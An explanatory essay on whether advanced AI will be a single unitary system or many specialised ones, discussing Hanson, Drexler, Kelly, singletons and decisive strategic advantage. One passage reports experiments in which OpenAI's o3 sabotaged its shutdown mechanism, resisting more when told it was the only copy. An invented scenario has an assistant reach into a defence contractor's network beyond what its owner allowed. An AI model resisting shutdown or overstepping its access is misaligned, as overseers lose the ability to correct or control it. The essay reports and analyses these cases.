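# Will Advanced AI Be One System or Many Specialised Ones?

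## What "one system" and "many systems" mean

People who study the future of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about the form that very capable AI will take. Some expect a unitary system, meaning one AI that has broad ability in a single set of learned parameters and acts under one set of goals. Others expect a society of AI systems, many of them specialised, that divide work, exchange results and together do what none of them does alone. The answer affects how suddenly AI could become powerful, who would hold that power and whether anyone could correct a mistake. Part of the disagreement is about terms. The AI systems of 2026 count as one or many depending on what one chooses to count, so the terms need to be defined before the arguments can be assessed.

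### Models, copies, agents and orchestrators

A general-purpose model is a single trained program that people can use for many different tasks. The best-known kind is the large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its developer starts with a huge collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and tunes them until the program predicts human writing well. The developer then trains it further, partly on following instructions and partly on problems whose answers a computer can check, before freezing the parameters and making the model available. After that, what the model does for a particular user depends largely on the text it receives, called the prompt. One customer can use it to draft a contract and another to find a software bug, both with the same parameters.

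A copy is one running instance of a model, and thousands can run at once from the same parameters. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, lists exact copying among the advantages of digital over biological intelligence. An operator can duplicate a system's memory along with its code, halt it, and resume it later with nothing lost. Copies also have no fixed location. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper on telling one AI mind from another, points out that a language model takes part in many conversations at once and runs on chips in widely separated data centres. Even a single conversation can move between chips, according to *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a law article about who should answer for the harm that AI does. Counting bodies, which works for people, therefore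 doesn't work for AI systems.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and taking actions. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is barely an agent. Arbel and colleagues give the example of a system asked to organise a poetry reading, which has to pick a venue, decide whom to invite and deal with clashing schedules without being told how. Most agents in 2026 are language models with access to tools, such as a program for running commands on a computer. One model can drive any number of agents, and one agent can use several models.

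An orchestrator splits a job, assigns the parts to other systems and combines the results. It may be ordinary software or another copy of the same model with instructions to manage the rest.

A recent experiment includes all of these. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic set 1,000 agents to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer could check step by step. All of them ran an early version of the same model, Claude Fable 5.2. One agent was the lead, with instructions to split the problem and hand out the parts. The other 999 were helpers, with instructions to expect work from the lead. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off virtual machine with no internet access, and the agents coordinated through a shared database, where they claimed tasks, left notes and logged what they had finished. The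 job took 28.7 hours, but Anthropic had supplied a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from an earlier version of the proof, which had taken a researcher and dozens of agents 11 days.

### Four questions inside one

The team that proved the theorem can equally well be described as a unitary system, since it had one set of parameters and one overall aim, or as a society of a thousand AI systems. Genewein and colleagues meet the same difficulty when they define superintelligence, and they avoid it by allowing a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances acting in parallel. That is reasonable for their purposes, but it hides the distinction in dispute here. Splitting "one or many" into four questions is more helpful, because the answers can differ.

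1. **Breadth:** how broad are the abilities of each system?
2. **Model count:** how many different models exist?
3. **Control:** do the systems act on shared goals, under one control?
4. **Ownership:** how many organisations own them?

Suppose a company runs a thousand copies of one model and gives each a different role. One copy sells the company's products, another audits the sales, a third handles tax, and a fourth designs the next product.

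In terms of breadth, the company's thousand copies are all generalists, though each does a narrow job. If the tax copy and the design copy swapped prompts, each would do the other's work. Genewein and colleagues call this sort of specialisation "often superficial", and they observe that today's teams of AI agents often owe their gains to working in parallel rather than to real differences between their members. If the company retrained each copy for its own job until their parameters diverged, it would have specialised systems in the full sense, and the number of models would also rise.

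It is not always easy to tell from the outside how many models are involved. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 as two products, but its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards against misuse on Fable. One small job can also involve many models. Arbel and colleagues open with an invented story in which a householder in 2030 lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service that runs on a rival company's model, and uses a cluster of cheap open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) to probe the router. Three months later the FBI comes to the house because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network, and nobody can say which AI was responsible or how many AIs were involved.

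Counting systems gets hard when the criterion is control, because an agent's working goals come partly from its training but also from its instructions and accumulated memory. Two copies with identical parameters can therefore have conflicting goals. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which researchers told three copies of the same model to rewrite the same piece of software, each in a different programming language. None of the copies had any information about the others at the start. They shared a model and an owner, but their goals were incompatible. The thousand copies in the example have a milder conflict, since the sales copy is instructed to close deals and the audit copy is instructed to stop bad ones. Judged by control, the copies start as many systems and become one only to the extent that an orchestrator or the company's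 managers can make their roles serve a single plan.

Arbel and colleagues use a thought experiment to show why goals matter more than parameters in deciding what counts as one system. Anna and Betty are identical twins, and whenever either of them does wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law has to treat the twins as separate agents. But suppose each twin is satisfied as long as either of them gets what she wants. Punishing only one of them then achieves nothing, so the law has to treat the pair as a single agent.

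A little evidence bears on whether copies of a model would care about one another. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers added a line to the prompt saying that the machine held the only copy of the model, and that the model would never run again, the models that already resisted shutdown resisted more. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models care about their copies. They may be right, but raising the stakes in a prompt might increase resistance for other reasons, and the result doesn't show whether a thousand copies with different jobs would cooperate.

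The example counts as one by ownership, which is mostly a matter of records showing which person or company answers for what an AI does. Arbel and colleagues call this "thin" identification, and they use "thick" for sorting AIs by their goals. They also show why the first doesn't settle the second: a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a murderous rampage is on Wal-Mart's payroll but is not carrying out its aims. A single owner's AIs can also have conflicting goals, since a developer may rent its model to a hundred rival firms, whose copies then work against each other. That arrangement has one model and one owner, but control is divided among the firms as it would be in any market.

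### A firm and a market for comparison

The thousand copies are unusual compared with human institutions. One such institution is a firm of specialists, such as an engineering company with its own lawyers and accountants. Another is a market in which many such firms compete.

| Question | A thousand copies of one model in one company | A firm of human specialists | A market of competing firms |
|---|---|---|---|
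| Breadth | General: any copy could take any role | Narrow: each person knows one trade well | Narrow: each person knows one trade well |
| Model count | One | In effect, one per person | In effect, one per person |
| Control | One management over a thousand sets of instructions | One management over people with private aims | Nobody controls the whole |
| Ownership | One | One | Many |

The company of copies looks like the firm in its lower two rows, but in the upper two it looks more like one very versatile person who can be in a thousand places at once. It may also be more unified than a firm can be. Genewein and colleagues point out that human organisations need deep hierarchies because people pass information slowly. An AI chief executive could almost literally talk to every employee, so it might not need most of the layers in between.

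Genewein and colleagues treat the firm and the market as two forms that groups of advanced agents could take. Agents might form something like a fully automated corporation, with aims that none of its members has individually. Or agents with separate aims might trade, using auctions and prices to coordinate. Genewein and colleagues doubt that either form will simply prevail, and ask which will arise in which situations.

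The table also suggests that some forecasts conflict less than they seem to. A forecaster who expects millions of AI agents and one who expects a single dominant model could both be right, because the first is counting copies and the second is counting models. Predicting that one company will own everything is a separate claim, and so is predicting that one set of goals will govern everything.

### Singletons and decisive strategic advantage

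Two terms from this debate concern control of the whole world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the first, "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory.

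A superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart would be a singleton, as would a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. Bostrom also allows for a singleton with no central governing body, which could arise if every advanced culture converged on the same values, or if a moral code spread everywhere and its followers enforced it. All of these could solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. A singleton "need not be monolithic", in Bostrom's words, and could contain an enormous variety of agents with goals of their own, as a liberal democracy does. The term therefore describes only control at the top level, not how general the systems are or how many models exist. A singleton could contain a million specialised systems, whereas a world with three equally powerful general systems under three governments would have no singleton.

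The second term, decisive strategic advantage, describes one way to reach a singleton: a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. The EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* sets the threshold at "complete world domination" and adds that what meets it depends on the holder's situation. A technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination also requires more than destruction, so an AI that wiped out humanity and itself in the same attack would never have held a decisive strategic advantage. Having the advantage doesn't guarantee a singleton, because the holder might decline to use it, and a singleton can also form without it, for instance by treaty.

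### The debate since 2008

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a series of blog posts about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, an event they nicknamed "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects those posts and the transcript of a debate they held in person in 2011. Hanson argued that powerful AI would arrive in a gradual and decentralised way, according to a summary on Econlib (2013). Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made a book-length case for taking seriously the possibility that one AI system could pull ahead and shape everything after it. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) objected to picturing advanced AI as a single mind and proposed a broad range of AI services instead. A month later OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, and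 models of that kind later became dominant in the field. By August 2025 companies were selling products that run several copies of a model on one task. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) lists Grok 4 Heavy and Claude Research as examples. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, gained teams of agents under a lead agent in February 2026, as *Claude Code Swarms* (2026) reported. Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) doubted that large swarms would bring dramatic gains in capability. Anthropic published the proof by its thousand agents three weeks later.

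## The argument from software and tools

Robin Hanson, who argued in 2008 that powerful AI would arrive gradually and in many places, accepts that machines will eventually do nearly every mental task better than people, but he doubts that there will be what he calls a "local explosion". He described such an explosion in a 2014 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. A single project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources would build a machine so weak that one person with ordinary tools could usually beat it. Within weeks, the same machine would be strong enough to take over the world. Hanson had just read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and he complained that Bostrom worked out the consequences of such an event in detail without arguing that anyone should expect it.

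Speed as such is not his objection. In a 2018 post on Overcoming Bias he wrote that he expects rapid change once AI can replace almost all human workers. In another post on Overcoming Bias he granted that this might come with little warning, and proposed that workers insure themselves with assets that pay out only if most jobs disappear. But he expects the change to happen all over the world and not inside one system. His case for this runs through several posts and two long conversations, in 2016 and 2019, and it has six steps:

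1. "Intelligence" means the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks.
2. Doing many tasks well takes thousands of good modules. (A module is a part of a mind or program that does a particular job and that someone can improve separately.)
3. Most of the value in tools lies in the more specific ones.
4. Complex systems improve through many small changes, and the choice of overall architecture matters little.
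5. The past half-century of ordinary software development is the right benchmark for AI.
6. So no single project can improve everything at once.

### Many tasks and many modules

If intelligence is an average, a machine has no single quantity of intelligence that an engineer can increase, so the engineer has to make it better at particular tasks. Hanson thinks that brains and computers both do their tasks by combining modules. Evolution gave the brain a large stock of good modules, and the software modules that programmers have built over about seventy years are still worse on the whole. To out-innovate the rest of the world in every area, a project would need better versions of thousands of modules. In the 2014 post, Hanson judged this to be far more work than a project the size of those that produced nuclear weapons or rockets could do.

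The claim about modules doesn't follow from the definition. Averaging a system's performance over many tasks doesn't show how many parts the system has. A pocket calculator uses a handful of procedures to do more different sums than anyone could list. So "thousands of modules" is an empirical claim about what it takes to do the tasks people care about, and most of Hanson's case rests on it.

### Specific tools and small improvements

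Hanson supports the claim mainly with a generalisation about tools. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, he said that there are a few very general tools and a great many specific ones, and that most of the total value is in the specific ones. He said the same pattern appears in what people learn at school and on the job, in what companies know, and in the advantages that nations have over one another. If each innovation improves one tool by some percentage, most innovations will add little to the total value, because most tools account for little of it. Even a big improvement to one of the most valuable tools will be small relative to the total.

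Intelligence could be an exception. Hanson concedes that there might be a "mother lode", a few big ideas that nobody has found yet, and that past progress would look just as piecemeal until somebody found it. But that requires intelligence to be simple, made of something like ten large pieces rather than 100,000 small ones. Hanson suspects that people believe in the simple version because they admire fields like mathematics, where a few ideas seem to explain everything, and because their model of a clever person is the mathematician John von Neumann, whose mind they assume was better in five ways rather than 100,000. This may be right about the psychology, but it is a guess about why people hold the belief and gives no independent reason to think the belief is false.

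Hanson bases his claim about architecture on his nine years as an AI researcher, which ended in the mid-1990s. He noticed that papers in the field usually included a box diagram of the system's architecture and attributed the results to that architecture. As far as he could tell, the good systems were good because somebody had worked hard on the details. On the podcast Manifold he described all innovation as "a few elegant ideas and lots of messy details". He gave AI Impacts an example of how the details can be missed. In a program of 100,000 lines, a hundred lines might take up 90% of the running time. If a brain worked like that, those hundred lines would fill 90% of its volume, because the parts of a brain run in parallel. A scientist who understood nearly all of the tissue could therefore still understand hardly any of the program.

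When he worked on AI, programmers mostly wrote the parts of a system by hand, so every detail took somebody's labour. That experience is a poor guide to a system whose details come from training.

The software benchmark comes from *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016), notes by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Hanson thought that, without a specific reason to expect AI to differ, forecasters should look at how widely a typical software insight has applied over the past half-century and how much of an advantage it gave its developers. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects AI to differ. The obvious reason to expect a difference is feedback, since better software helps people write better software. Hanson answered in the 2014 post that feedback helps everyone. If it works nearly as well outside a project as inside, the project gains nothing on the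 rest of the world. A project could keep its discoveries secret, but it would then give up the revenue from selling them.

Hanson illustrated his conclusion with somebody in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming, that it will be powerful, and that it has to do with iron and coal. This person might picture a blacksmith who forges himself an industry, then waves it about in the city square and orders everyone to bow down. The picture is silly because industry is spread across thousands of places and needed thousands of inventions. Hanson thinks people make the same mistake when they expect one project to build a superintelligence. The analogy explains his view well, but it only persuades people who already accept that intelligence is like industry in these respects.

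### What doubling one module does

Hanson told Open Philanthropy that the more modules a system has, the less any one improvement adds. To illustrate this, suppose a system has 1,000 modules, each with a score of 1, and its performance is the average of the scores. Doubling one module's score raises the average to (999 + 2) / 1,000 = 1.001, a gain of 0.1%. To double the whole system's performance through that module alone, a project would have to make it 1,001 times as good. Making ten modules ten times as good would raise the average by 9%.

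The example assumes that all modules carry equal weight. Doubling a module that carried a tenth of the weight would raise the average by 10%, so the effect of improving one module depends on how unequal the weights are. The example also assumes that the modules' contributions simply add up, which is a little odd given Hanson's own view that most tasks need many modules working together. If a task fails whenever one part fails, improving 999 of 1,000 parts may achieve nothing until the last one is fixed. A reader commenting on Hanson's 2018 post at Overcoming Bias gave the first nuclear bomb as an example. The many improvements behind it added nothing to the explosive yield until together they took it from zero to 22 kilotons. Small steps in research can therefore produce a large jump in what a system does.

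A more serious problem arises if one of the modules is the ability to learn, as Open Philanthropy replied to Hanson in 2016. Its staff thought it unlikely that a few insights would directly improve an AI's performance in many areas, but found it more plausible that they would let an AI learn very quickly how to improve itself in those areas.

Suppose the learning module in the example determines how fast the other 999 improve, so that each improves by 1% a month when the learning score is 1 and by 2% a month when it is 2. Doubling the learning score from 1 to 2 still raises the average by only 0.1% at first, but after five years the average is 81% higher than it would have been.

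If the learning module also improves itself by the same rule, its score *L* grows faster than exponentially. It follows d*L*/d*t* = 0.01*L*², with *t* in months, so *L* = *L*₀ / (1 − 0.01*L*₀*t*), where *L*₀ is the starting score. The score goes to infinity after 100 months if it starts at 1, and after 50 months if it starts at 2. A real machine would run short of hardware, data or experiments first, but the equation shows why someone who thinks of learning as one module would take an explosion seriously.

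In the 2014 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson had already denied that learning is one module. He wrote that to be much better at learning, a project would have to be much better at "hundreds of specific kinds of learning". The example can include this if 200 of the 1,000 modules are separate kinds of learning, each of which determines how fast four of the other 800 improve. If self-improvement is left out, doubling one kind of learning then raises the average by about 0.4% after five years.

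| What the project doubles | Rise at once | Rise after five years, compared with no doubling |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary skill | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| One learning module that serves all 999 others | 0.1% | 81% |
| One of 200 learning modules that serve four skills each | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The figures are invented, but most other choices of figures would also show a gap between the last two rows. Whether a single project could quickly get ahead of the others depends much more on how many kinds of learning produce the skills than on how many skills there are.

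Hanson's second answer came from economics. Models of growth sometimes contain quantities that could, in theory, increase each other until growth explodes, but he told Open Philanthropy that this rarely happens in practice. That is a fair warning about equations like the one above, but it is weaker as evidence about AI, because "rarely" allows exceptions and Hanson accepts that growth has sped up enormously a few times in human history.

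The reply about learning also weakens the evidence for thousands of modules. Open Philanthropy's staff accepted that the finished AI might be very complicated, but suggested that a small set of learning methods would have produced the complexity. If so, the intricacy of a brain or a successful program doesn't show that somebody would have to find each piece separately.

### Lumpiness

Hanson uses "lumpiness" to mean the extent to which progress comes in a few large steps rather than many small ones. In the 2018 post on Overcoming Bias, he called unusually lumpy progress the main reason he knew of to expect one AI system to pull ahead of the others. A large advance might put one team far ahead of its rivals, rather than giving it a small lead that soon disappears.

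Hanson measured lumpiness by citations, on the theory that bigger advances attract more of them. He relied on a paper in *Science* which found that citations follow the same distribution in most fields, once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. A paper with 50 citations in a field that averages 10 scores 5, and so does a paper with 10 citations in a field that averages 2. Many papers get few citations and a small number get a lot, but Hanson told AI Impacts that the most-cited papers still account for a relatively small share of the total. He expected recent machine learning to look much like other fields, and said he would take it as evidence against his view if its citations turned out to be far more unequal.

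A curve that is the same for every field might not measure lumpiness at all, as Hanson acknowledged in a note he added to the post a few days later. Researchers may cite a paper according to its rank within its field, so that the best paper of the year gets the most citations whether it is slightly better than the next one or a hundred times better. Every field would then produce the same curve however lumpy its progress was. Hanson thought this unlikely and asked for evidence. But nothing in the citation data rules it out, and citations at best record what other researchers found useful, which is different from how much better a machine became. Hanson suggested that data on the value of patents might be more relevant, and that seems right.

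Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go. Yudkowsky pointed out that it had discarded everything humans knew about the game and got better as a result, very quickly. He thought this fit his view much better than Hanson's. Hanson replied that one large earthquake shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how earthquakes are distributed, although two in a row would be stronger evidence. He later told AI Impacts that the original AlphaGo was a large single advance, but no larger than others in seventy years of computing. He also recalled an analysis in which Go programs' progress looked unusual when plotted against time but ordinary when plotted against the computing power they used.

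This defence is reasonable for a single case, but if every impressive result counts as one more earthquake, then nothing could count against the view. Hanson has, however, said what would change his mind. The "most obvious thing", he told AI Impacts, would be innovations that made a big difference to the performance of a whole system. He suggested an experiment in which researchers would build many systems, vary the architecture and the amount of effort separately, and see how much each contributes. An architecture that improved performance by 10% would be useful to developers but wouldn't decide who leads, whereas one that improved it by a factor of ten or a hundred could suddenly put the team that found it that far ahead. He also said that he would give weight to evidence of an important difference in architecture between human brains and those of other primates.

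### Kelly's many dimensions

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer and the founding executive editor of *Wired*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. In an essay on what he called the myth of a superhuman AI, Kelly (2017) argued that intelligence isn't a single dimension. He asks the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel, which nobody has a scientific way to do. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could manage, but it has other abilities that are much weaker than ours. Kelly expects AI to be similarly varied, with engineers building many kinds of artificial mind. Most will be narrow, and some will be unlike anything in nature, just as no bird has a propeller or fixed wings. He expects them to combine into complicated societies of mind, but he doesn't expect any single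 entity to do everything better than humans. He compares the result to the explosion of new species in the Cambrian period rather than to a nuclear explosion.

Kelly bases this on an engineering rule about trade-offs, "You cannot optimize every dimension." A Swiss army knife does many things acceptably but none of them very well, and Kelly sees no evidence that thinking is an exception to the rule. He notes that two centuries after the industrial revolution, there is a machine that beats people at each physical feat, but no single machine beats an average person at all of them.

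Kelly and Hanson are on the same side here, but they disagree more than it seems. Hanson's average gives "smarter" a clear meaning, and he expects machines to overtake people on nearly every task. Kelly thinks "smarter than humans" has no meaning, which goes too far. A system that was better than a person on every dimension would be ahead however we weighted the dimensions, so we don't need a single scale to say that it outclasses the person.

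The rule about trade-offs is also limited because it compares designs that have the same resources. A generalist with a thousand times the computing power of a specialist might beat it at the specialist's own job. A generalist can also use tools such as calculators without having their abilities built in. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, finds Kelly's essay unconvincing and says that machine intelligence will almost certainly surpass ours eventually. Kelly's objection to "thinkism", his term for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress, is still sound. Working out how cells age requires experiments, and living cells can't be hurried, so even a system with every mental skill would have to wait for results.

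### The forecast and the structure

In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson said human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI* pointed out that AI researchers at the time typically gave figures of around 50 years. Hanson didn't trust those figures. He preferred to ask people who had worked on one problem for twenty years how far their own area had come, and then to extrapolate. He said he would be "very surprised" if anyone with broad experience of AI thought the field was close to human-level AI.

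The forecast of a century now looks very hard to defend, even if more recent predictions turn out too early. Seven years after the forecast, a thousand copies of one model can write a checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in little more than a day. Recent forecasts are also much shorter. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's median date for a fully automated coder (the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software) moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) plots median forecasts from well-known researchers and forecasting groups on a scale that ends in 2046. According to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, many experts began predicting in early 2026 that an intelligence explosion was imminent.

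Hanson has since changed his mind about the future. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, a later blog post, he argues that innovation depends on population, that world population will peak in about thirty years and then fall, and that innovation will stop for centuries unless cheap human-level AI comes first. *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It* describes such a pause as his default vision of the future and human-level AI before it as one of several "off chances". In Info-Tech's interview *Robin Hanson*, from about ten years after his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, he said there is still a substantial chance that the first human-level AI will be an emulation, a copy of a particular person's brain running on a computer. He also still thinks catastrophe is unlikely. In a July 2024 debate with the AI commentator Liron Shapira, which revisited the 2008 arguments in the light of recent progress,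 he put the chance of AI doom below 1%, while Shapira put it at around 50%.

The structural argument could hold even if the forecast is wrong. Intelligence might consist of thousands of pieces that a huge industry finds very quickly, in which case AI would come early and still come from many sources. But Hanson connected the argument to the forecast. He told AI Impacts that if AI could arrive in a single lump, an expected wait of two centuries would mean a 1 in 200 chance every year, which is high enough to worry about. If progress is smooth, the wait might be 10% longer or shorter than expected, and an early surprise is close to impossible. He was confident that progress was smooth and that the field was far from its goal, so he ruled out an early surprise.

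At least one of those beliefs was wrong. Perhaps Hanson was right about the pieces but misjudged how many were left or how fast people would find them. Or perhaps a general method of learning supplied many pieces at once, as Open Philanthropy's staff had suggested. Hanson recognised this source of disagreement in 2019. He said that somebody who thinks existing machine-learning systems could do basically everything if they were big enough will have a very different view from somebody who thinks the right techniques are still missing. He leaned towards the second view, because computers had long ago passed the processing power of a cockroach and nobody could build a machine that did everything a cockroach does. The progress of general-purpose models since then is evidence for the first view. It doesn't prove that one project can leave the others behind, because a powerful learning method can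 spread between developers like any other idea.

Hanson argued that people impressed by machine learning exaggerate how unstructured it is. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a 2019 post on his blog about Drexler's report, he wrote that even the best systems of the day had a lot of internal structure and that systems of much larger scope would need a lot more. He also noted that his own argument had always concerned lumps of innovation, the size of the steps by which AI improves, whereas Drexler's concerned lumps of task, the range of jobs that one system has to do because splitting them up would be too inefficient. AI might improve by thousands of small steps, shared among hundreds of laboratories, and every laboratory might still end up with one large system that does everything.

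## The argument that general capability will be assembled from many parts

Hanson's argument leaves open how many systems each laboratory will end up with. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, addressed that question in the 2019 report that Hanson was reviewing. He expected general capability to come from a growing collection of task-focused systems, which he called Comprehensive AI Services. Unlike Hanson, he thought AI could speed up its own development very sharply, and he wanted to show that this wouldn't require a single machine that rebuilds itself.

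### What a service is

A service, in Drexler's sense, is a task that an AI system performs for a client, either a person or another program, with a bounded result, resources and time. His standard example is translation. A system will translate a chemistry textbook better if it understands chemistry, and a superb translator might also need to know a great deal about history and human motives. Drexler argued in a 2018 talk that such a system is still only a mathematical function that turns one string of characters into another. It has no further goal once it has produced the translation. A system can therefore have extremely broad knowledge and still perform only a narrow task.

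Services can be agents. A self-driving car has to plan and make decisions, and Drexler counts it as an agent that provides a service. He sees little use for an agent with an open-ended goal, which would keep looking for ways to advance that goal for as long as it existed. He also expects services to use other services, as a car's guidance system uses its vision system, so the whole would be "neither atomized nor monolithic".

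### Learning a skill and using it

Drexler distinguishes two meanings of "intelligent". We call a child intelligent because the child learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because the expert solves hard problems. An expert who took a drug that blocked new long-term memories could still solve those problems. In people the two abilities nearly always go together, but AI developers routinely separate them by training a model and then freezing it. People who imagine a single superintelligence usually imagine it getting cleverer as it works, and Drexler thinks they have confused the two meanings.

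Separating training from use also saves time and money. If a thousand self-driving cars send their data to one training centre, they supply a thousand hours of driving experience every hour, and each car's share of the training cost falls to a thousandth. A car that learned only from its own mistakes would be far behind. Drexler concludes that most improvement will happen in a central development process, which produces new versions for people to test before release, rather than inside the systems that do the work.

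Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who published a summary of the report in January 2019, thought this missed part of the worry. A system whose parameters no longer change can still learn and plan while it is in use if it can write to external memory. Agents in 2026 often have such memory.

### How the collection becomes general

A fixed list of services would always leave some tasks uncovered, so Drexler includes services that develop other services. Suppose a farmer wants a system that identifies wheat diseases from photographs, and nobody has built one. One service collects the farmer's requirements, another finds an existing image system that comes close to meeting them, and a third gathers pictures and trains that system further. Others test the result and monitor it in use. The collection can therefore produce a system for a task that none of its existing services could do. Artificial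 general intelligence, or AGI, is the usual name for an AI that can do any mental task a person can. In the 2018 talk, Drexler said that "Comprehensive" takes the place of "General" in his version, and that he avoided the usual term because people take it to mean an agent.

The collection also needs a way to match tasks with services. Drexler suggests representing both as vectors, long lists of numbers, so that similar tasks and services lie close together. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, (**t** · **s**) / (|**t**| |**s**|), where **t** is the task's vector and **s** is the service's. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, and in a space with many dimensions it is close to 0 for most random pairs. The shopping company Alibaba was already using this kind of search to recommend products from among billions.

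Drexler pictures each service as a tile that covers part of the space of possible tasks. A task that falls into a gap between tiles goes to the services that develop new services. These can handle an enormous range of tasks, but they respond slowly the first time because they have to find data and train a new system.

### Faster research without a self-improving machine

The argument for rapid progress is that AI will gradually automate all human tasks, including those of AI research. These include designing training methods, writing benchmarks, searching for better network structures and laying out chips. Drexler points out that none of them requires a system that can do everything. By 2018 researchers had already used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a score, to design neural networks that outperformed those designed by human experts. Each gain gives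 researchers a better tool for finding the next one. The cycle can become very fast without any program modifying itself, because one program helps to build another and developers replace the old with the new.

Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) and Peter McCluskey's *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019) both compare the report with Drexler's earlier work on nanotechnology, in which he had proposed something similar. He first wrote about tiny machines that copy themselves, and later recommended factories in which no single machine could copy itself.

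The argument shows that rapid improvement doesn't need a self-modifying agent, but not that developers will keep the parts separate. It also barely addresses who will own them. Drexler himself thought automated research could occur with either strong or weak centralisation, so one company might own every service.

### Designing a drug

*Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler's later retrospective on his essays, describes how institutions divide ambitious projects into planning, criticism, choice, execution and review, and proposes giving AI systems the same roles. Suppose, for example, that a company wants a pill that kills a species of drug-resistant bacteria.

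Planning starts with a conversation between one system and the company's chemists, which the system turns into a specification. The drug must block a certain enzyme, survive the stomach, spare the liver and cost less than a set amount. Several competing models then generate molecules, simulate how each would behave, score it against the specification and try again. Other models check the molecules for problems, such as a resemblance to a known poison or a structure that no factory could make cheaply.

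People choose from a shortlist that explains the trade-offs. If one candidate drug is more potent and another has milder side effects, the managers and doctors decide which matters more. Execution consists of bounded jobs, each with its own budget and deadline. One system plans the chemical synthesis, another runs the laboratory robots, and a third analyses the measurements. The law requires human approval for trials on patients.

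At review, the company compares the results with the predictions. If the chosen molecule damages liver cells, the planners get the data and start again. Developers also use the results to train a better predictor of liver damage, which replaces the old one wherever the company uses it. The company's managers have the goal of curing infections and have arranged the work to serve it, but none of the systems involved has that goal.

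McCluskey considered a similar case, a cure for cancer, and guessed that human checks might delay it by hours or by months compared with a single agent working alone. He thought most people would accept the delay. Ngo expected competition to weaken this arrangement. He argued that once a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice, the company has no reason to keep the executive, and it may give the combined system a goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

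### Would the parts stay separate?

Shah accepted that services would come first, because developers can build structured systems sooner and with less computing power, but he doubted that they would last. He concluded from deep learning, the training of large neural networks, that systems trained end to end do better than systems that people have divided up by hand. End-to-end training scores only the final result and lets the system find its own intermediate steps. Shah wrote that it had already done better in computer vision and language processing, and was starting to in robotics. An end-to-end drug designer would take in a description of the bacteria and put out a molecule, and nobody could separate its planning from its criticism.

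Drexler accepts end-to-end training for particular tasks, but he asks what it would mean to apply it to all tasks at once, since a learner needs a reward to train on. In the 2018 talk, he listed organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the control of tennis-playing robots, and asked what reward could cover them all and why anyone would call them one task. His report adds that training on a single task can leave out useful experience. Children often chase balls in playgrounds but rarely into the road, so a system that learns only from driving will hardly ever see it happen. Drexler would therefore have the driving system draw on a model of human behaviour trained elsewhere.

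Language models have since shown that training on a single score can produce broad abilities, which few people expected in 2018. The score measures how well a system predicts the next word, and the system improves by learning chemistry, Greek and much of what people have written about children and balls, though tennis is harder to learn from text. The playground example now counts against Drexler's argument, because broad training supplies the knowledge that narrow training leaves out and can put it in the same system.

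Drexler told Shah by email that the intuition in favour of integrated agents comes from an "illusion of simplicity", in which people draw a box around complicated machinery and forget that it is still inside. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a general agent would be simple. But Shah claimed that nobody would have to design the machinery, because training would produce it.

After the exchange, Shah was less sure that they disagreed about goals, since an integrated system might still specialise in one bounded task. A reader of his summary pointed out that systems can be partly integrated. For example, a translation service and a keyboard's auto-correction could share one language model and send their errors back to it, so that training the model improved both. Shah broadly agreed but expected the shared part to become harder for people to interpret.

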